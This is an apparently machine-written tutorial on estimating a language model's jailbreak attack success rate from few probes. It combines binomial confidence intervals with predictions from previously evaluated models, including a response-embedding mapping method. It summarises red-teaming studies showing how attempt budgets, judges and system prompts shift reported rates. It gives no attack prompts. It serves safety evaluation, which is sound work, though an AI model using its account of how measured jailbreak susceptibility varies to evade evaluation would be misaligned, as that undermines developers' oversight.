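# Estimating jailbreak success rates from few probes by combining direct sampling with prior-based estimates

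## What an attack success rate measures and why probes are scarce

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the standard measure of how susceptible a model is to jailbreaks. An evaluator sends the model a fixed set of adversarial prompts and reports the share for which the response counts as a success for the attacker. Developers use the ASR to compare models or check whether a new safeguard has helped, and security researchers use it to rank attacks.

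Measuring a model's attack success rate in full can take thousands of queries, so evaluators look for ways to estimate it from far fewer, between 1 and 100. They can use the model's own responses to those few prompts, and they can predict its rate from the stored results of similar models already tested on the full prompt set. An estimate from a few responses is noisy, and a prediction from other models can be off by an amount that isn't known in advance. Combining the two can be more accurate than using either alone.

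### The five ingredients

Before anyone can estimate an ASR, five things have to be fixed:

- the prompt set;
- the attack, meaning whatever procedure turns a plain harmful request into the text actually sent (it may be nothing at all);
- the target model, together with its settings, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer puts before every conversation) and the sampling temperature, which governs how much responses vary from one try to the next;
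- the judge, which is the rule, model or person that labels a response as a success or a failure;
- the number of attempts per prompt, with a rule for turning several attempts into one verdict.

Write M for the number of prompts in the set, and let Y_j be 1 if the judge labels the target's response to prompt j a success and 0 if not. With one attempt per prompt,

ASR = (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_M) / M.

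An evaluator who cannot send all M prompts sends only m of them, called probes, and must estimate the average over all M from those m results.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model's attack success rate (ASR) changes with the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when two ASRs can be compared. They borrow a distinction from inferential statistics between an estimate, which is the number an experiment produces, and an estimand, which is the quantity it is meant to measure. Two ASRs support a conclusion about which model is safer only if their estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own estimand accurately (measurement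 validity). Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that enrolling more patients would not fix.

### How each ingredient moves the number

The most obvious mismatches between reported success rates come from differences in the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues revisit a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 for two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The first attack drew 392 responses per prompt and kept the most promising one, while the second drew only one. If a prompt works one time in a hundred, its chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so the first attack could have come out far ahead without being any better per try. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unmodified prompts 50 times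 at a high temperature on a smaller Llama 2 model, they got a rate of 0.83. An earlier study reported a single-attempt rate of 0.31 for that model and prompt set, though with a different judge.

The attempt budget can even change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on a small open model and found success rates of 64% for the first and 32% for the second. After they changed how many responses each attack could draw and how one of them organised its search, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. They ran each setup once on 50 requests and made both changes together, so the reversal does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts, but it does show that the original ranking depended on the setup. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, three of the five methods also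 lost a substantial part of their success rate under a tighter budget.

An attack's success rate also depends on its internal settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one published attack on a 7-billion-parameter model in nine configurations, using the same 100 prompts. The best configuration reached 69%, and the average over all nine was 39.7%. For a second attack on the same model, the best of 36 configurations reached 81%, while the average was about 16%. Anyone predicting a new model's ASR under either attack therefore has to specify whether they mean the best configuration's rate or the average.

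The judge can shift the figure almost from one end of the scale to the other. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks in two ways across 150 pairs of request and model. Keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase, gave 144 successes, or 96.0%. A language model instructed to rate how specific and convincing each answer was gave 4, or 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers read had merely given the request back. These two judges measure different things, avoidance of refusal phrases in one case and something closer to useful help in the other. (A judge can also simply be wrong, and wrong more often about some models than about others, which bears on how far to trust an estimate.)

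Prompt sets can be flawed too, although they are easier to inspect than judges. Chouldechova and colleagues read a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found many that a model could answer without breaking any provider's rules. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

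The ASR also depends on the target's settings. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) ran one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts and measured the ASR of each version on the same prompt set. The rates ranged from 0.221 to 0.796, so a model with a changed system prompt has to count as a new target, even though its weights are unchanged.

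Stored results from other models can be used unadjusted to predict a target's ASR only if the prompts, attack, judge and attempt budget match those for the target. If an evaluator labels the old responses by keyword and the new ones with a stricter judge, the prediction will be systematically too high, and adding more reference models with the same keyword labels will not correct this.

### Why full evaluation costs so much

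Helm and colleagues sent their full set of 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers. Collecting one response per prompt from each model took about 215,000 calls. They also sent the set to a single Gemma model under each of 100 system prompts, again collecting one response per prompt, which took about 262,000 more calls.

Each call cost little. A later and larger part of the same project, on transferring defences between models, used about 1.5 million calls and cost around $1,000, although the researchers kept eight models out of the defence-tuning step because of their price. A full evaluation of one cheap model is therefore affordable, and an evaluator who needs only that should probably run it. But every fine-tune (a further round of training on new data), revised system prompt or change of inference-time context creates a new target, and the old ASR does not carry over. A developer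 who tries 20 system prompts before a launch would need 52,440 calls to evaluate them all fully, compared with 200 at ten probes per prompt.

Judging the responses can add to the cost. Keyword matching is free, and Helm and colleagues applied it to every response. Using a language model to judge them all was too expensive, so for predicting ASR they used one on 493 of the prompts across 79 models, which still required 38,947 judgments. Human labels would cost even more.

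### Few prompts and few attempts

Evaluators run short of data in two ways, and the remedies differ.

The more common shortage is of prompts. The evaluator has seen the target respond to 10 prompts and wants to know how it would respond to 2,622. A different ten might have given quite a different answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used only ten evaluation prompts, so one changed verdict moves the ASR by 10 percentage points. When they reran attacks with new random seeds, the ASR varied by up to 20 points for most configurations and by 50 for one. They attributed this partly to the size of the set.

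Attempts per prompt are also scarce. Language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Monteuuis and colleagues note that if the one recorded attempt succeeds, a single-attempt test treats a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time. Suppose two models each have a single-attempt ASR of 0.30. Every prompt has a 30% chance of success on the first model, while on the second, 30% of the prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who can try each prompt ten times will succeed on about 97% of the prompts against the first model and 30% against the second. One attempt per prompt cannot distinguish the models, even with all 2,622 prompts. Estimating ASR@N, the share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, therefore requires other methods, such as the one in *Statistical Estimation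 of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026).

Most of what follows is about having too few prompts, each attempted once. An evaluator learns more about the single-attempt ASR from ten calls spread over ten prompts than from ten calls on one prompt.

### Bias, variance and error

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess. "Divide the successes by the number of probes" is one, and so is "ignore the probes and answer 0.5". We can judge a rule by the guesses it would produce if we applied it many times to the same target, with a fresh draw of probes each time. The bias is the average guess minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and their own average, so it measures how spread out the guesses are, not how close they are to the true value.

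What an evaluator cares about is the distance from the truth, and there are two usual ways to average it. Mean absolute error (MAE) takes the plain distance, ignoring sign. Mean squared error squares each distance first, so that one miss of 0.20 counts as much as four misses of 0.10. The squared version has a convenient property:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

A biased rule can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one if its variance is low enough. Suppose a target's true ASR is 0.40 and the evaluator has five probes, drawn at random. The share of successes among them is an unbiased estimate, since it averages 0.40 over many draws. But it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and it equals 0.4 about 35% of the time. Its variance is 0.048, which is also its mean squared error because it has no bias, and its MAE is about 0.17. A prediction that is always 0.50 has a bias of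 0.10 and zero variance, so its mean squared error is 0.01 and its MAE is 0.10, both lower than the unbiased estimate's.

The prediction has the lower mean squared error only below 24 probes. The variance of the sampled share is inversely proportional to the number of probes, while the prediction's error stays at 0.10, so the two rules tie at 24 probes and the sample is increasingly more accurate after that. With a real target, the evaluator doesn't know the prediction's error, only how far the same method has missed on earlier models whose full ASR is on file. The root-mean-square size of those misses, written tau, is the usual way to express how much weight a prediction deserves.

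Published tests mostly report MAE. Helm and colleagues compute it by taking the absolute difference between each estimate and the target's ASR on the full set, then averaging over the models they held out for testing. The full-set ASR comes from one sampled response per prompt, so it would change slightly on a second run. With 2,622 prompts and independent responses, its standard deviation is at most about 0.01, which is small compared with the errors of estimates made from a few probes.

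### A running example

The calculations from here on use the following invented case. A developer has rewritten the system prompt of a deployed model, which makes it a new target. An evaluator draws 10 probes at random from a pool of 2,622 prompts and sends each one once. The judge labels 3 of the 10 responses as successes. The evaluator also has stored results for a group of reference models on all 2,622 prompts, with the same judge and one attempt per prompt, and uses them to predict an ASR of 0.45 for the target. This prediction method had a typical error, tau, of 0.12 on earlier models. The evaluator wants to estimate the share of responses the judge would label as successes if the target received the whole pool.

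## Estimating the rate from the probes alone

The direct estimate is the share of successes among the target's own probes, which is 3 out of 10, or 0.30, in the running example. It needs no reference models and assumes only that the evaluator drew the probes at random from the pool. An evaluator who takes the first ten prompts in the file may get ten variations on one request, and the error formulas below won't apply.

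### The standard error

Let p be the target's ASR on the full pool. A probe drawn at random succeeds with probability p, because a share p of the prompts in the pool succeed. Its outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a mean of p and a variance of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging m independent outcomes leaves the mean at p and divides the variance by m. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the direct estimate and the true rate:

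SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / m).

The draws are not quite independent because the evaluator sends each prompt only once. For m probes from a pool of M prompts, this multiplies the variance by (M − m)/(M − 1), a finite-pool correction that reaches zero when the evaluator has sent every prompt. The correction lowers the standard error by less than 0.2% for 10 probes out of 2,622, but by 29% for 100 probes out of 200.

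With a true rate of 0.4, the errors are as follows.

| Probes (m) | Standard error, large pool | Mean absolute error, large pool | Standard error, pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.219 | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.120 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.104 |
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.035 |

Halving the error takes four times as many probes. With about five or more probes, the mean absolute error is roughly four fifths of the standard error, which helps when reading published tests.

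Because p is unknown, the evaluator substitutes the direct estimate. In the running example, this gives a standard error of sqrt(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 0.145. A more cautious evaluator can use p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, which gives a maximum of 0.158 for ten probes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under every score, along with the number of questions.

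### Why the textbook interval fails

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule that is meant to contain the true rate in 95% of repeated draws. The rule's coverage is the share of draws in which the range actually contains the true rate. The textbook rule takes the direct estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.02 to 0.58 for 3 successes in 10. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, and the central limit theorem justifies using it when the sample is large.

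The normal-approximation interval is unreliable with only ten probes. With 1 or 2 successes, its lower end falls below zero, which is impossible for a rate. With no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0, even though ten failures don't prove that the true rate is zero.

Coverage is also poor. With ten probes and a true rate of 0.4, the textbook interval contains 0.4 only if the evaluator sees between 2 and 6 successes, which happens 90% of the time. If the true rate is 0.1, coverage drops to 65%, because 35% of the time all ten probes fail and the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

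Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the rule more broadly by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 artificial evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often an interval contained the right one. The normal interval did so less often than its stated level, and far less often at the smaller sizes. Even at 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

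The bootstrap, a common substitute, did poorly too. It resamples the observed results with replacement and uses the spread of the resampled averages as the interval. If all ten probes failed, every resample contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval is also a single point.

Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations in general, provided they have many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands. They disagree over small evaluations, and the simulations show that the normal interval is unreliable for 1 to 100 probes. The simulations may even understate the problem for jailbreaks, because the simulated rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas a well-defended model's ASR may be close to zero, where the normal interval performs worst.

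The bootstrap result also affects how to read a published estimate of how many prompts are enough. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) resampled their results from *GuidedBench*, a benchmark of 200 harmful questions, 1,000 times at sizes from 10 to 200 and plotted the width of the 95% interval for the ASR. The average width across all attacks fell sharply up to about 100 questions, then more slowly, to 6.21 percentage points at 200. They concluded that 200 questions were enough to tell attacks apart, since the gaps between attacks usually exceeded 10 points.

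That width doesn't apply to an ASR computed from yes-or-no verdicts. GuidedBench scores each response by the share of listed harmful details it contains, and these fractional scores vary less than verdicts of 0 or 1 with the same average. At a true rate of 0.4, a yes-or-no ASR from 200 prompts drawn from a large pool has a 95% interval about 13.6 points wide. The curve flattens because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so any benchmark would show the same pattern. At 10 or 20 questions, the bootstrap probably made the intervals too narrow.

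### Two intervals that work

The Wilson interval starts from the same normal approximation but uses the standard error differently. The textbook rule computes one standard error from the observed share and applies it to every candidate rate. Wilson's rule gives each candidate rate p its own standard error, sqrt(p(1 − p)/m), and keeps the candidate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Writing d for the direct estimate and z for 1.96, and solving the resulting quadratic equation for the two endpoints, gives

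[d + z²/(2m) ± z × sqrt(d(1 − d)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m).

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is (0.300 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.60. The centre is closer to 0.5 than the direct estimate of 0.3. The interval always stays between 0 and 1 and never shrinks to a point.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. For 3 successes in 10 probes, its lower end is 0.07, the rate at which 3 or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is 0.65, the rate at which 3 or fewer would. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but its intervals are wider. The Wilson interval's coverage is near 95% on average but can fall below it. With ten probes, it is 98% at a true rate of 0.4 and 93% at 0.1.

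Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that treats all rates as equally likely before the first probe. For 3 successes in 10 the Bayesian interval runs from 0.11 to 0.61, almost the same as Wilson's. (Reference models can supply a more informative starting point, which is one way of weighting the two estimates.)

Ten probes leave the rate very uncertain, whichever interval the evaluator picks. The target may comply with about one prompt in nine or with more than half of them. The 0.45 predicted from the reference models lies well inside all these intervals, so the probes don't contradict it, even though the direct estimate is 0.15 lower.

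### When no probe succeeds

If every probe fails, the direct estimate is 0, and the useful question is how high the true rate could still be. The chance of m failures in a row is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

For ten probes the bound is 0.26, so a target that would comply with about 680 of the 2,622 prompts has a 5% chance of refusing all ten. For 50 probes the bound is 0.058, or about 150 prompts.

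When m is reasonably large, the bound is close to 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 0.30 for ten probes and 0.06 for fifty. For five probes it gives 0.60, well above the exact 0.45, so the exact formula is worth using at that size.

Both versions are one-sided, so they put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper end is higher, at 0.31 for ten failures and 0.07 for fifty. Anyone reporting an upper limit should state whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

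An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to bring the one-sided bound down to 1%. Estimating rates that low requires other methods, some of which a later section covers.

### New prompts or repeated responses

An evaluator with ten calls can send ten prompts once each or two prompts five times each. Comparing these plans requires separating the randomness in which prompts the evaluator drew from the randomness in how the target responded to them.

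Let x be the chance that a given prompt succeeds on a single attempt. It differs from prompt to prompt, and its average over the pool is the long-run one-attempt ASR. The variance of a single outcome then splits exactly into a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part:

p(1 − p) = Var(x) + average of x(1 − x).

If the evaluator sends n prompts K times each and averages all the results, the variance of the estimate is

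[Var(x) + (average of x(1 − x))/K] / n.

Repeats shrink only the within-prompt part of the variance, whereas new prompts shrink both parts. Miller gives an example where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-prompt part is 1/12 and the within-prompt part is 1/6. Collecting K responses per prompt instead of one multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two responses cut it by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. But collecting two responses per prompt takes twice as many calls, and using those calls on twice as many prompts would halve the variance.

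With ten calls in Miller's case, the standard error is 0.158 for ten prompts sent once, 0.183 for five sent twice, 0.242 for two sent five times, and 0.316 for one sent ten times. How much accuracy is lost by repeating prompts depends on the target. Both models in the earlier pair have an ASR of 0.30. If every prompt works 30% of the time, repeating loses no accuracy because the prompts are interchangeable. In the other model, 30% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so each repeat wastes a call. For estimating a one-attempt rate with equally priced calls, new prompts are never worse than repeats.

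Repeats can make sense when prompts cost more than responses. Some attacks spend many calls tailoring the text to each request, after which another response from the target is cheap. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as one response, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is

K = sqrt(c × within-prompt part / between-prompt part).

In Miller's example with c = 8, that comes to 4. Repeating prompts is also the only option once the evaluator has used the whole pool. The finite-pool correction does not remove the within-prompt noise when estimating the long-run rate rather than the outcome of one particular run.

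One mistake in analyzing repeated responses is to treat them all as independent. Suppose an evaluator in Miller's example sends 5 prompts 20 times each and puts m = 100 into the standard error formula. The formula gives 0.05, but the true standard error is about 0.135 because the evaluator has tested only 5 prompts.

The other mistake is to count a prompt as a success if any of its responses succeeds, which measures ASR@N rather than the one-attempt rate. Nguyen and colleagues repeated unmodified requests and found a success rate of 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% when they read the answers informally themselves. They could not tell whether the extra successes came from real weaknesses that more sampling had exposed or from incoherent answers that got past the judge.

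Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove within-prompt noise, because this changes the system under test. A prompt that works 30% of the time at the deployed temperature may never work at temperature zero, and one that works 70% of the time may always work. In Miller's evenly spread example, the change triples the between-prompt variance from 1/12 to 1/4. This offsets the loss of within-prompt variance, so the variance of a single outcome is unchanged. In other cases the average rate also shifts, which biases the estimate.

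### Prompts that resemble each other

A new prompt adds less information about the success rate if it is a near-copy of one already sent. If a pool combines a few attack templates with many requests, ten prompts from one template may succeed or fail together. Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school mathematics problems with many variants per template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

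The usual formula for this loss multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)r, where V is the number of prompts per group and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Qiu estimated r at 0.74 from pilot data, so the formula predicts that ten variants per template raise the standard deviation by a factor of 2.77. The measured factor on held-out questions was 3.52. It was higher because the spread-out design sampled much of a small pool of templates, which made its scores vary less than the formula assumes. Finite-pool corrections raised the prediction to 3.49. Omitting them produced errors of 13% to 21% on this benchmark and 25% to 35% on a coding benchmark.

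Grouping mattered much less on the coding benchmark, where drawing 40 tasks from two software repositories gave a standard deviation only 1.25 times that of drawing 40 tasks at random. Qiu did not test adversarial prompts, for which the effect of grouping could be anywhere between these cases.

An evaluator who draws probes at random from the whole pool, and wants only the ASR on that pool, doesn't need this correction, because the standard error formula already holds however similar the prompts are. The correction is for evaluators who pick a few templates and send many prompts from each, or who want to generalise to templates outside the pool. They can't count on fixing their intervals after sampling. When Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole repositories, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository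 provides no information about how much repositories differ.

### Stratified sampling over harm categories

A random draw of ten probes may include five about fraud and none about weapons. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing the number of probes from each category in advance. The evaluator computes the fraction of probes that succeed in each category, then averages these fractions, weighting each by its category's share of the pool.

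If the number of probes in each category is proportional to its size, the variance of the estimate (again for a large pool) is

[p(1 − p) − variance of the category rates] / m,

with the categories weighted by size. The gain therefore depends entirely on how much the categories differ. Suppose half the pool has a success rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.7. The overall rate is 0.4 and the variance of the category rates is 0.09, so five probes from each half give a standard error of 0.122, compared with 0.155 for ten drawn from the whole pool.

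Stratifying by real harm categories may help much less. In GuidedBench, the average score over the tested attacks and models ranged from 29.8% on illegal money-making to 4.0% on terrorism, but most of the questions are in categories nearer the middle. Treating these averages as yes-or-no success rates and weighting them by category size gives a variance between categories of about 0.0065, while p(1 − p) is about 0.144. Stratifying would therefore cut the variance of the estimate by roughly 5% and the standard error by about 2%. Categories could differ more for a single model under a single attack than they do in these averages.

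Grouping prompts by difficulty may work better than grouping them by topic. On the coding benchmark, Qiu drew tasks and then reweighted the results so that each difficulty level counted in proportion to its share of the full set (post-stratification). The standard deviation was about 5.5 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks without reweighting, so the variance fell by about 40%. For adversarial prompts, difficulty ratings could come from stored results on reference models.

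With very few probes, the evaluator can use only a few groups. GuidedBench has 15 core categories, so an evaluator with ten probes would have to merge some of them. Fifteen probes would allow one per category, but a plain average of the results would give a category of 4 questions as much influence as one of 27. Weighting by category size removes that bias, but the result for all 27 questions in the largest category still depends on a single verdict.

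## Predicting the rate from models already evaluated

An evaluator can roughly estimate the target's ASR from stored results on other models before sending any probes. The crudest prediction is the average ASR of those models. Better methods give more weight to reference models that resemble the target, judging resemblance by whether the models come from the same company, are about as capable, or answer the probes similarly.

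### Population and family means

Let y_i be the ASR of reference model i on the full prompt set, and n the number of reference models. The population mean is

(y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n) / n.

This prediction is the same for every target and doesn't use the probes, so sending more of them doesn't improve it. Its error depends on how much models differ. If the target and the n reference models are independent draws from a population whose rates have variance V, the mean squared error is V(1 + 1/n). The V term comes from the target's distance from the population average, and the V/n term comes from the error in estimating that average. With 50 reference models, V/n is 2% of V, so adding more models barely reduces the error.

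The 100 Gemma system prompts illustrate how large V can be. If their rates were evenly spaced from 0.221 to 0.796, the standard deviation would be about 0.17. The population mean would then be about as accurate an estimate as one from nine random probes.

In the jailbreak study by Helm and colleagues, the population mean on the same prompts was 0.513 when scored by keyword matching and 0.226 when scored by a language model judge.

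A family mean averages only the reference models from the target's provider, on the assumption that one company's models have had similar safety training. Twelve of the 24 providers in the jailbreak study contributed only one model, so there is often little to average. When no reference model came from the target's provider, Helm and colleagues used the population mean instead.

In the running example, the target is a deployed model with a rewritten system prompt, so the most similar targets are versions of the same model with other system prompts. If the evaluator has stored results for those, their average ASR is probably a better guess than the average over all companies. But this average gives the same prediction for every system prompt the developer might write.

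### Prediction from general capability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They measured the capability of both sides by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Writing logit(p) for the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), they fitted

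logit(ASR) = b + k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)].

With the median values over targets (k = 1.73 and b = −0.79), the predicted ASR is 31% when the two models are equally capable, and 9% when the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.80. A curve fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also predicted the rates of newer closed models from OpenAI and Google fairly closely. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability suggested, but later Llama releases were not, so a family's mean rate can also be a poor predictor for a new model in that family.

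These predictions can't be used directly as estimates of one-attempt ASR, because Panfilov and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and kept the best result over several attacks. A model's recorded capability score also stays the same when its system prompt changes, so the predicted rate does too.

### Mapping models by their responses

The Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS) is a map on which models lie close together if they answer the same probes similarly. The evaluator places the target on the map and predicts its ASR from the known rates of the reference models. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) used DKPS to predict scores on ordinary benchmarks, and the jailbreak study applied it to ASRs.

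The evaluator first sends m probes to the target and looks up the reference models' stored responses to the same prompts, which requires no new calls to those models.

An embedding model then turns every response into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so two polite refusals end up close together, while a refusal and a page of instructions end up far apart. If a model has answered the same probe r times, the evaluator averages the r vectors. Write X_ij for the averaged vector of model i on probe j:

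X_ij = (vector of response 1 + … + vector of response r) / r.

The distance between models i and h is the root-mean-square distance between their vectors over the m probes:

D_ih = sqrt[(|X_i1 − X_h1|² + … + |X_im − X_hm|²) / m].

Classical multidimensional scaling converts this table of distances into coordinates, much as one could redraw a map of cities from a chart of the distances between them. The evaluator squares every distance, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds the mean of the whole table, and multiplies by −1/2:

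B_ih = −1/2 × (D_ih² − mean of row i − mean of column h + overall mean).

If the distances fit exactly into ordinary flat space, B_ih is the product of the two models' coordinates, measured from the centre of the map and summed over its axes. Recovering the coordinates from B takes its eigenvectors, which are lists of one number per model that B only stretches or shrinks. The factor by which B stretches one is its eigenvalue. The evaluator keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the coordinate of model i on axis k is

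z_ik = sqrt(eigenvalue k) × entry i of eigenvector k,

with each eigenvector scaled to length 1. The first axis accounts for as much of the spread between models as one axis can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Both papers use eight axes by default.

The last step is a regression. The evaluator fits the reference models' known ASRs to their coordinates by least squares, then inserts the target's coordinates:

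predicted ASR = β_0 + β_1 z_1 + … + β_d z_d.

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

### A worked case

Suppose three reference models lie on a line, with A at position 0, B at 1 and C at 3, and have ASRs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The target's responses put it at a distance of 2 from A, 1 from B and 1 from C. The squared distances are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Target | Row mean |
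|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Target | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The overall mean is 2.5. The entry of B for models A and C is −1/2 × (9 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 2.5) = −2.25, and for A and the target it is −1/2 × (4 − 3.5 − 1.5 + 2.5) = −0.75. The full matrix B has one nonzero eigenvalue, 5, and gives the coordinates −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. These are the original positions minus their average of 1.5, so the target lies at position 2.

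The reference models' rates fall exactly on the line 0.1 + 0.2 × position. At position 2, the predicted ASR is 0.5, compared with a population mean of 0.37. The scaling could equally have produced the mirror image of this map, which would make the slope negative but leave the prediction unchanged.

Nearest-neighbour prediction is an alternative to the line. It gives the target the ASR of the closest reference model, or the average if several tie. Here B and C tie, and their average is also 0.5. The two methods differ more for a target outside the range of the reference models. At position 5 the line gives 1.1, which becomes 1, while the nearest neighbour gives C's rate of 0.7. A nearest-neighbour prediction can never exceed the highest rate among the reference models. The line can, but no reference model lies out there to confirm that it stays straight. (A later section covers how to spot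 such targets.)

With real responses, the distances never fit on one line, so the evaluator has to choose how many axes to keep. Keeping too few leaves out differences that matter, but keeping too many gives the regression more coefficients than it can estimate reliably from the reference models. Helm and colleagues found that four or eight axes worked well on all four benchmarks in the cached-responses paper, while 32 gave larger errors.

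### Why the target's responses need no judge

These steps predict the target's ASR without judging any of its responses, which helps when the judge is slow or expensive. The map depends only on the text of the responses, and the regression uses only stored success rates. Switching judges doesn't change the map, but the reference models then need success rates from the new judge. The direct estimate does need verdicts on the target's responses, and so does the Rasch model, which the next section covers.

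The probes don't have to be harmful. In the jailbreak study, Helm and colleagues built a separate map from each category of prompt and used it to predict ASRs in all the categories by averaging the rates of the five nearest models. Every map gave lower errors than the population mean, including one built from harmless control prompts that resemble harmful ones in form or style. That map ranked near the middle of the maps built from harmful categories. An evaluator could predict a model's ASR without asking it for anything dangerous, but would then have no direct estimate to check the prediction against, because harmless probes don't measure how often attacks succeed.

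They also compared the maps for 11 harmful categories, using 70 probes per map. Categories whose prompts were similar in meaning tended to produce similar maps, with a correlation of 0.649 between prompt distances and map distances.

Some of the distance between models on these maps may have little to do with safety. When Helm and colleagues grouped the 82 models by distance alone, three models with very low ASRs and distinctive refusals formed one group. Another group contained 12 models, all either reasoning-style or small to mid-sized open models, which suggests that answering style also affects distance. The regression can give such differences a coefficient near zero, but only if the reference set is large enough to establish that these differences don't affect the ASR.

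### A theorem and its assumptions

The cached-responses paper includes a proof that nearest-neighbour prediction in DKPS eventually beats the direct estimate. Fix any set of fewer than M probes on which the direct estimate has some error. Then, with high probability, the nearest-neighbour prediction has a lower mean squared error once there are enough reference models and enough repeated responses. The proof rests on three assumptions:

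- The ASR varies smoothly with position. For some constant γ, the ASRs of two models never differ by more than γ times the distance between their true positions on the map.
- The reference models can cover the space densely. They come at random from the same population as the target, and every neighbourhood in that population has some chance of supplying a model, so a large enough set will include one very close to any target.
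- Each model has answered each probe often enough. The number of repeats r must grow faster than n³, unless the models run at temperature 0, where one response is enough because all repeats are the same.

Let s be the distance on the map between the target and its nearest neighbour, and let c be the largest error in any model's position. The true positions of the two models are then at most s + 2c apart, so the prediction's error is at most γ(s + 2c). Adding reference models reduces s, and adding repeats reduces c. The direct estimate's error doesn't shrink because the number of probes is fixed, so the prediction eventually becomes more accurate than the direct estimate.

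The theorem doesn't specify how many reference models that takes. In the worked case γ is 0.2, and with ten probes and a true rate of 0.4 the direct estimate's standard error is 0.155. Guaranteeing a smaller error than that would require a reference model within about 0.77 units, assuming the models' positions are known exactly. On a line, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes roughly twice as many reference models. If models spread out over all eight axes of a map, it takes about 2^8 = 256 times as many, so a set of 50 would have to grow to 12,800. The number is far smaller if models differ mainly along two or three axes, but the proof doesn't establish whether they do.

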